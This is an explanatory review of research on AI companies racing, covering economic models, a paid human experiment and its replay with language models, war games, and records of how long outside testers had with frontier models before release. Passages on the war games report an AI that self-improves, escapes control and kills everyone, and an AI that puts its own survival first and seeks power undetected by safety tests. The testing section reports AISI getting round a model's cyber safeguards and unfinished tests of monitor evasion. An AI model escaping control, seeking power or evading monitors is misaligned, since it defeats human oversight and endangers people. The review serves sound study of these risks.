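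Companies could reduce enmity by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes, which makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. If the lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, the companies pledge half of the prize, and they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 68%. The promise has to cover every competitor, and they have to believe that a winner powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit would still pay.

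In Armstrong's model, each new team brings its own ability, whereas the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies. Each company splits its share between speed and safety. In this model, when there are more companies, more of the pool goes to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, every company races even though it expects to be worse off as a result.

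Dziuda explained why a company might race anyway in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Below the same number of companies, giving each one more computing power lowers the risk, because they spend some of it on safety, but above that number it raises the risk.

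Both models assume that only the winner's AI matters. They therefore leave out one possible benefit of having rivals, that a second company could help by having built an aligned model, as Elaris does in Steven Veld's scenario.

### What customers, courts and regulators can do

Unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, real companies answer to customers, courts and regulators. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how each can reward safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

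Customers who can judge a product will pay more for a safe one and avoid a dangerous one, and a company that hopes to sell to them for years has a reputation to protect. Liability law makes a company pay for the harm its products do, so preventing harm can be cheaper. Regulators can require a minimum of testing and publish what they learn. Askell and colleagues think customers, liability and regulation are the most plausible reason why drug companies do not race to the bottom, even though a drug earns more if it reaches the market early. Together, these pressures have raised "the bottom" to a level that most people accept.

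Companies may also gain less from speed than Armstrong's model assumes. The second company into a market can copy the first one's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite research that found these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they say their own argument analyzes the more pessimistic case.

All these rewards depend on someone being able to tell how dangerous a product is and penalize its maker. Askell and colleagues gave several reasons why this may not work for AI.

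Nobody can measure the danger well. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, and its developers often cannot predict when it will fail. Waiting to see which products cause accidents does not help customers if the first serious accident is irreversible. A company may also underinvest in safety because it honestly believes its systems are safer than they are.

The harm falls on people who never bought the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Third parties cannot punish a company by buying from a competitor, and future generations cannot even sue.

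**A company can cause more harm than it can lose.** Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 trillion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its share sale, can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $15 billion. If it cared only about profit, it would spend at most $15 billion on prevention. Liability would not add to this incentive in the case of a takeover, because the company would lose its value anyway and no court would be left to award damages.

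Regulators may be badly informed or too slow. They need detailed knowledge of the technology, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. If one company suddenly got years ahead, it might also have enough power to ignore customers' opinions or the law.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as seeking only profit, though they do not believe this is true. They think other motives will nearly always push companies towards more safety, so a company that seeks only profit is a worst case.

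### When a shared disaster makes companies hold back

Armstrong's teams each make only one decision, whereas companies make many and can watch one another as they do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, studied whether two such companies, interested only in profit, would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

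In one model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions also improve, at a steady rate slower than full speed, and this raises the safety threshold, the level of AI ability that people can handle at that moment. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the stronger company's AI is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the AI moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

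Whether the companies race depends on how the danger compares with the extra profit growth that speed would bring. In an invented example, a company's own full-speed progress adds 25% a year to its profits, its rival's takes away 15%, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is above the safety threshold. If both companies race, their profits each grow by 10% a year. If the threshold rises at 40% of full speed and both keep exactly to it, their profits each grow by 4% a year and they run no risk. Racing together therefore adds 6 percentage points of growth, and both companies prefer it if the disaster rate is below 6% a year.

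If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the speed of the safety threshold avoids the danger until the rival catches up, but loses 15 of its 25 points of growth (60%). The leader does better to keep racing unless the disaster rate is above 15% a year.

| Disaster rate while AI is above the safety threshold | Behaviour that can last |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | Only racing |
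| Between 6% and 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

In the low-danger case, the companies would still race at a disaster rate of 5% a year, which amounts to about a 39% chance of a disaster within ten years. A promise to each other to hold back would not help, because both companies prefer the outcome in which both race. This is because a company in this model loses only its future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would hold back more readily if they took any account of the harm to other people.

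In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example, which uses different numbers, a company has a small lead and its AI is exactly at the threshold. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to it, measured against its current profits. Slowing down until its rival draws level is worth only 0.340 if the rival then goes on racing, but about 0.370 if the rival then keeps to the safe pace too. On those figures, the company should try slowing down if it thinks there is a better than one-in-six chance that its rival will join in.

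This kind of pacing is demanding for the leader, because the company behind continues at full speed until it catches up, after which both keep to the threshold. If the companies' AI is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races permanently, even though it would have agreed to pace at an earlier stage. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when companies are more patient about profits.

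In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied companies that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot see each other's decisions clearly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

The same three ranges appear in the theory behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players. Two careful players earn 59 each. A careless player facing a careful one earns 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its earnings, so careful play is stable only if the risk of disaster is at least about 52%. Careless play is stable until the risk exceeds about 92%. Both cut-offs are high because the reward for winning is large.

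However, in some models, more danger does not make anyone stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and its size has no effect on the race. This is plausible for a company that expects to suffer the same catastrophe whatever it does, and this resembles Dziuda's explanation of why companies race at a loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can lower the danger by slowing down, so the size of the danger matters to it.

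### Whether companies should know how strong their rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. The 80% and 40% risks above assume that every team knows everyone's ability. They also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own, and when no team knows even that. With enmity at 0.5 and abilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average risks:

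| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that knows its rival is just behind has to cut safety sharply to stay in front, and a team that knows it is weak may take more risk. Teams without this knowledge have less reason to do either. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the model's settings. In the table, the risk is lower when every team knows all the teams' abilities than when each knows only its own. But with enmity at 1 and abilities ranging from 0 to 2, two teams face a 42% risk when they know both abilities and a 33% risk when each knows only its own.

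Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the harm from public knowledge to an extreme assumption in Armstrong's model, that the slightest advantage guarantees a win. If luck also plays a part, as it does in real research, a company gains less from small cuts to safety. Companies that learn they are far apart then relax, while those that learn they are close still cut corners. Emery and colleagues found that the relaxing effect is larger unless small leads decide the race, so public knowledge usually makes the race safer. They also dropped Armstrong's assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When the losers' AI can cause one too, the risk rises, because weaker companies cut more corners and each company relies on the others to be careful.

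Fudenberg and Koh found a different benefit of information, which is that seeing a rival's newest model sooner can make pacing last. They assumed that a company's newest model stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time before it is deployed. A company that has agreed to pace can then secretly race for that long before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built up. A longer delay makes this more tempting. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last whatever the delay. If the danger is low, pacing can't last however short the delay is. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough.

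The closer the disaster rate is to the lower cut-off, the shorter the delay must be for pacing to survive. With the invented growth rates above and future profits discounted at 12% a year, pacing could survive a delay of up to about six years if the disaster rate were 10% a year, but only about eight months if it were 6.5%. According to Simon Willison, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally for more than a month before releasing it. A delay of that length would matter only if the disaster rate were very near the cut-off. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the delay.

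The two models disagree about the effect of information because companies use it differently in each. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once. Learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners, and they can't respond to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep making choices, so they can speed up when they see a rival do so, and a rival that expects this has less reason to speed up first. The information itself also differs. In Armstrong's model it is about ability, which is fixed before the race begins, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it is about the results of each company's choices.

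Frontier companies release several models a year and can change their plans between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to the present situation. Armstrong's better describes a final dash, in which a company believes that the next model will decide the race and that nobody will have time to respond.

The companies in these models all know how great the danger is, but real companies do not. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and estimates an AI system's danger from the most dangerous ability the tests have detected. That estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, halving their sensitivity doubles the average underestimate. Bova and colleagues name competition between AI companies as one reason why testing may be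 insufficient. A race could therefore weaken a company's tests and so help convince it that the danger is low enough to justify racing.

### One company's restraint against a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan quantified the difference between one company slowing down and all of them doing so. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on stronger AI, and uses the rest to serve customers.

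Danger rises with the AI's ability and falls as safety knowledge grows each month. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every company keeps some value and one wins a large prize. A company that finishes a year before its two rivals, which finish at the same time, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

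| | Computing power for research on stronger AI | Length of dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that delays AI by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company at 0.06%, the others free to choose | 35% at the others | About 20 months at the others | 57% |
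| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Racing companies have less reason to slow down than companies under a common rule, because each loses more by waiting and counts only part of the benefit. Under a common rule, the companies lose 0.25% by waiting a month, because profits come a month later. Jointly they lose nothing else, since one of them still wins the prize. Slowing is therefore worth it as long as another month cuts the total danger, which Gan measures by adding up the monthly risks, by more than 0.25 percentage points. A racing company that waits a month alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It also counts only a third of the danger it removes, since the other two companies get the rest of the benefit. It will wait only if the month cuts the total danger by more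 than three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3 points, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

Gan found it hard to separate the effects of the prize and the shared danger. If a lottery awarded the prize, the companies would slow almost to a halt and the risk would fall to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If each company bore the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall only to 33%. Removing the prize as well would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. The companies would race at half of all computing power only with both causes present, because each multiplies the other.

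If one company alone slows to the common-rule level, it achieves 27% of what the rule would achieve. Its two rivals respond by slowing a little, from 50% to 35%, but they are still moving fast and either can cause the catastrophe. The company that slowed would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in eighty, so its board seems unlikely to agree to slow down alone.

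Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint by one company. In their model, according to the University of Chicago, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace makes its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small step toward restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's standard case is exactly at that threshold, so a slightly different assumption could make rivals either slow down or speed up. The 27% figure is for a much larger step, which does make rivals slow down.

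Requiring more safety work does not by itself end the race. In the model, if every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing companies would put all the rest into research on stronger AI and none into serving customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the companies down in the model.

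Gan found one alternative to a common rule. If every company published all its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would choose to slow to the common-rule pace. Full publication removes the lead, whereas teams in Armstrong's model only learn how large it is. But publishing everything would give every finding to foreign companies outside the arrangement, and a company that published late or kept some research private would regain part of the reward for racing.

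### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are its members' judgments. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses the same model, and Gan describes its numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. The calculation shows how the risk changes under these assumptions when the rules of the contest change.

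Some of the conclusions hold even when the inputs change a lot. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize then explains less of the gap than the shared danger does, averaged over the two orders of removing them. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months, and the risk is again about 4%.

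Under some other assumptions, no strength of competition in the model makes companies settle on a 50% research share. This happens if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, and companies then race at the maximum of 95% when competition has its standard strength. It also happens if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because the losses from delay and the shared danger would then push companies past 50% even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that these figures are not directly comparable with the model's, which should be higher because it applies only if AI progress suddenly becomes very fast. That is reasonable, but the size of the benefit then depends on a number about which experts disagree widely.

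Each company in Gan's model also picks one research share and keeps it. The companies therefore cannot react to each other over time, and the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found in the middle range of danger cannot arise. Gan acknowledges that companies might behave differently if they could observe and respond to each other's leads. The comparison therefore probably understates what companies could do without a common rule if they could see each other's progress. It probably also overstates what a common rule could do, since few governments would accept a delay of more than four years while foreign companies carried on. The rule that allows only 12 months of delay, with a remaining risk of 47%, looks more realistic.

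The most important input is how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. Gan assumes that a year of research at the normal 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of ability by 64%. Gan derives this figure from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, racing companies put 95% of their computing power into research and the risk rises to 89%. If it is a quarter more productive, the companies speed up and the risk ends at 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach at the old speed. If time brought no safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to dangerous AI, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

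## Experiments and war games about racing

The companies in these models calculate what each choice is worth and take the best one. People are less consistent, so researchers have also studied how people choose in simplified races. One group ran a controlled experiment with several hundred paid players and later gave the same game to language models. Others run war games, in which about a dozen officials and experts spend a few hours playing the roles of governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself.

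### Strangers racing for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing one other company to "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

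1. In each round, both players choose at the same moment between a safe move, which takes them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them 1.5 steps.
2. The round also pays a few points. Two safe players get 1 point each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which will be the last.
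4. The player who has taken more steps wins 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, they share the prize.
5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, as may both players after a tie. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In the 60% group, a winner who made six unsafe moves in nine rounds would have a 40% chance of a setback. A loser never has a setback and keeps the points from the rounds.

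Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk to affect how often the player chose unsafe moves. They measured that appetite by offering six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

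Neither effect appeared. Players in the two groups behaved almost identically, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves. The table compares their moves from the second round on with predictions in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which come from a model in which players tend to copy whichever simple strategy earns more.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe moves, predicted | Unsafe moves, observed |
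|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players took more risks than the others, though a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in twenty. A version of the theory in which players only weakly favor the choices that earn more matches the results better, but its settings were chosen to fit the data.

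The rules may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the prize from 50 points to 100, so the player's expected total goes from 59 points to about 99. The player with the slightest lead gets the whole prize, an assumption that Emery and colleagues criticised in Armstrong's model.

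### How players answered their rivals

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Exploratory analysis like this is weaker evidence than a registered test, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

Players' clearest tendency was to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. For a player who had just played safe and whose position in the race was about average, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.64). If that player would otherwise have chosen an unsafe move half the time, they would now do so about 65% of the time.

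Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model gives a smaller effect. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and would raise the same player's chance of a reckless move from 50% to 57%. The effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model lets each pair of players have its own general level of recklessness and measures only what the rival's last move adds to it. This may understate the effect, since a pair can become reckless by responding to each other's moves. The direction is plausible in both models, but the size is uncertain.

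The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for a player one step ahead than for a player who was level. This result is barely statistically significant, and it stops being significant when the analysis leaves out how each player opened the race. After a player had made an unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. Fear of falling behind is a reasonable explanation for the first result but not the second.

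The rules also give a losing player little reason to play safe. The player earns more in every round by playing unsafe and can suffer a setback only by catching up. A real company in third place could suffer one without catching up, for example if its model broke into a hospital's network.

That difference comes from a larger one, which is that a setback in the experiment costs the winner a few pounds and harms no one else. In a takeover, the careful company would suffer along with the careless one. Some people might take fewer risks if they could ruin others, and some might race anyway, for the reason Dziuda gave. The experiment cannot distinguish these responses. Its players were also individuals on a recruitment website, with no board, safety team or regulator, and nearly half came from South Africa.

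The most important limit is that the experiment could not show whether rivalry makes companies spend less on safety, the first of the four claims. Every player had a rival, and the prize always went to whoever was ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the size of the risk, so they had no players who faced the same choice between speed and safety with nobody to beat. Such players might have chosen unsafe moves about half the time too, since an unsafe move also paid more in each round.

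### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe moves 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to that at 54%, but the other models were far from it:

- GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%.
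- Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Players differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. Its behaviour was closer to the theoretical prediction than the human players' behaviour, which hardly changed with the risk. The human players also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did.

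Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two small OpenAI models. In mathematical models of the race, adding competitors usually raises the danger. In these races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so these results do not show that adding competitors is harmless.

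The models responded most strongly to a description of the executive they were playing. Replacing the most cautious of six descriptions with the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, human players' measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also doubtful that the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers told the same game as a different story, in one case by 34 points. Larger models would probably do better on such a test, but the sensitivity to wording is a reason not to treat any of them as stand-ins for company managers.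 *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has the same problem. In that project, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that built them and compete for money, computing power and influence.

### *Intelligence Rising*

War games are less controlled than experiments but simulate richer situations. *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the development of advanced AI, has the longest record. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version and lessons from 30 events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

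Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual format of these war games. Four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, for four to five hours. Larger groups can add Google or another company. When each country has only one company, the rivalry between the companies is also a rivalry between the countries, so the game cannot show which of the two makes the teams hurry.

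For TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, a reporter watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a war game in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. By 2027 in the game, AI at the level of human experts was within reach, and no team had put any of its limited resources into safety research that turn. The moderator warned the players that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time unless they cooperated, but they kept racing. One team eventually released a powerful model without being sure that it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

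This is a clear case of premature deployment, and it happened after an explicit warning. But the players had little reason to be careful, since they could lose only the game. The ending also depended heavily on the designers. As TIME notes, the nonprofit that runs the game believes that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and the game's rules reflect that view. The players chose to neglect safety research, and under those rules extinction was the expected result.

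The game's purpose could also affect its results. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, hoped that players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong. A moderator with that aim has a reason to let a reckless team suffer the consequences. The 43 games also shared the same assumptions, so they are not independent pieces of evidence that racing ends in disaster.

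Governments and research institutes run similar exercises, mainly for practice. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that White House officials began playing out American and Chinese moves against each other in 2022. The results are secret. RAND, the American research institute behind the *"Day After" AGI Games*, has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and industry leaders for crises caused by advanced AI.

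### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The group that wrote *AI 2027* also runs exercises based on it. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, playing roles such as the American President and the President's chief of staff. One player represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, which grew more capable each round at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts.

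Adler rolled dice to set the AI's initial values, which produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Dice are a fair way to represent uncertainty about alignment, but they meant that these values did not depend on how hard the companies had raced. An exercise with this rule can explore whether people notice a misaligned AI and how they respond, but it cannot test whether racing caused the misalignment.

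A participant in two other exercises reported opposite outcomes. In the first, the human side won easily after an American government far more worried and competent than the organisers expect led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, the AI won easily after China sought a pause and failed to get one. The United States and its leading company were ahead and did not care enough about takeover to accept a pause. China, which had less computing power and little to offer, could not persuade even partners such as Brazil to back its proposal.

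In that second game, the American companies tested their models for safety, but mainly for flagrant misconduct. The AI avoided such misconduct, so the tests did not detect that it was seeking power. One AI system also came to dominate. Systems running in OpenAI's data centres made up about a fifth of the world's AI population at the start and slightly over half at one point. Competition did not keep the AIs in balance, even though the public had access to frontier models for part of the game.

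The company players were told to act as they expected real companies to act, so the way they treated safety shows what well-informed people believe about frontier companies. Some of these players have worked at such companies, and their beliefs may be right, but their behaviour in the game cannot confirm those beliefs.

### Which claims this evidence reaches

Both the paid players and the war gamers kept taking risks after learning what those risks were. More than half of the moves in the 90% group were unsafe, and the teams in Paris kept racing after the moderator's warning. This weakens the argument that companies will slow down once they understand the danger. It does not show that competition caused the risk-taking, because nobody in either setting made the same decisions without a rival.

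In the experiment, players were also more likely to play safe when their rival had just done so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires this behaviour in the middle range of danger. The behaviour suggests that a company's first visible choice matters. The experiment gives weak support for this, since players who opened with an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to make more unsafe moves later.

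The experiment and the war games provide little evidence about the second and third claims, that lost safety work allows a dangerous model to be deployed and that such a model takes control. A formula sets the chance of a setback in the experiment, and dice, rules and moderators determine much of the AI's goals and abilities in the games. The safety tests in the exercise missed the AI's power-seeking. This is a useful warning about what such tests check for, but more time with the same tests would not have caught it.

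The war games provide the most evidence on the fourth claim, that no company can stop alone and nobody stops them all. In the two contrasting exercises, a pause succeeded when the government with the most computing power proposed it and failed when a weaker government did. Both exercises concern states, however, and none of the war games includes the situation the claim describes, in which an American company stops while its American competitors carry on.

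## How long companies tested their models before release

Players in the war games could only guess how AI companies behave, but release records show part of what the companies did. If competition makes companies cut safety work, the time they allow for testing a new model should shrink as rivals get closer.

Companies rarely publish how long their own staff test a model. Most known figures concern outside testers, who test a model for days or weeks before its public release. METR measures what models can do without human help, Apollo Research looks for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

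### The *Financial Times* report of 2025

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of competitors, including new Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also lists Meta, Google and xAI as competitors.

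Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had less than a week with o3. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person who knew the GPT-4 tests and said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. A week of testing would have missed those abilities unless testers had since become much faster.

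A person involved in testing o3 explained the hurry by saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand alone would also tempt a monopoly to hurry, so this explanation doesn't show that competition was the cause.

Two other complaints were about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check how dangerous someone could make its models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on specialised data, for example about biology. The *Financial Times* found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave one such result for GPT-4o and none for any newer model. The company also had testers work on checkpoints, unfinished versions that it then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

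OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning, that it documented its methods openly, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

An older case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Staff told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the final safety tests into about a week. According to Windows Central, OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. I find the early invitations more telling than the number of days, because a company that has already fixed its launch date is unlikely to let test results change it.

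The accounts are anonymous, and some may come from people who had lost an argument inside the company, but OpenAI's own report on o3 partly supports them. It stated that METR tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days, though outside testers as a group also received the final candidates. That is longer than the "days" in the newspaper, so access evidently varied between testers. METR still said that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

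### Access times from 2023 to 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the figures that companies and testers have made public on how long testers had access to models before release. An AI model gathered the entries and miclchen spot-checked them, so a few may be wrong. Many releases have no published figure.

Several times in 2026, testers could not fully test a model before its release. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take too long. AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, AISI had limited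 time and did not complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring during long tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although Anthropic let similar American organisations test it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

| Model and release | Testing time before release | Source | What rivals were doing |
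|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months in all | Windows Central | Anthropic released its first Claude model that month |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testers: "a number of weeks" | miclchen | GPT-4 was 11 months old |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers: about 2.5 months; final safety tests: about a week | miclchen; *The Washington Post* | Google's conference opened the next day |
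| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR: 6 days | miclchen | Claude 3.5 Sonnet was three months old |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR: about a week | miclchen | GPT-4.5 followed within days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: a week | METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days old |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | None | GPT-4.5 was a month old |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers: under a week; METR: 15 days | Windows Central; OpenAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro was three weeks old |
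| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | None | GPT-5 followed a month later |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: three weeks | miclchen | Grok 4 was a month old |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI: a week at most | miclchen | GPT-5 was seven weeks old |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: two weeks | METR | Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI: 8 days | miclchen | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was five days old |
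| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI: 3 working days | miclchen | OpenAI released a stronger cyber model that month |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown | None | GPT-5.5 came out that month |
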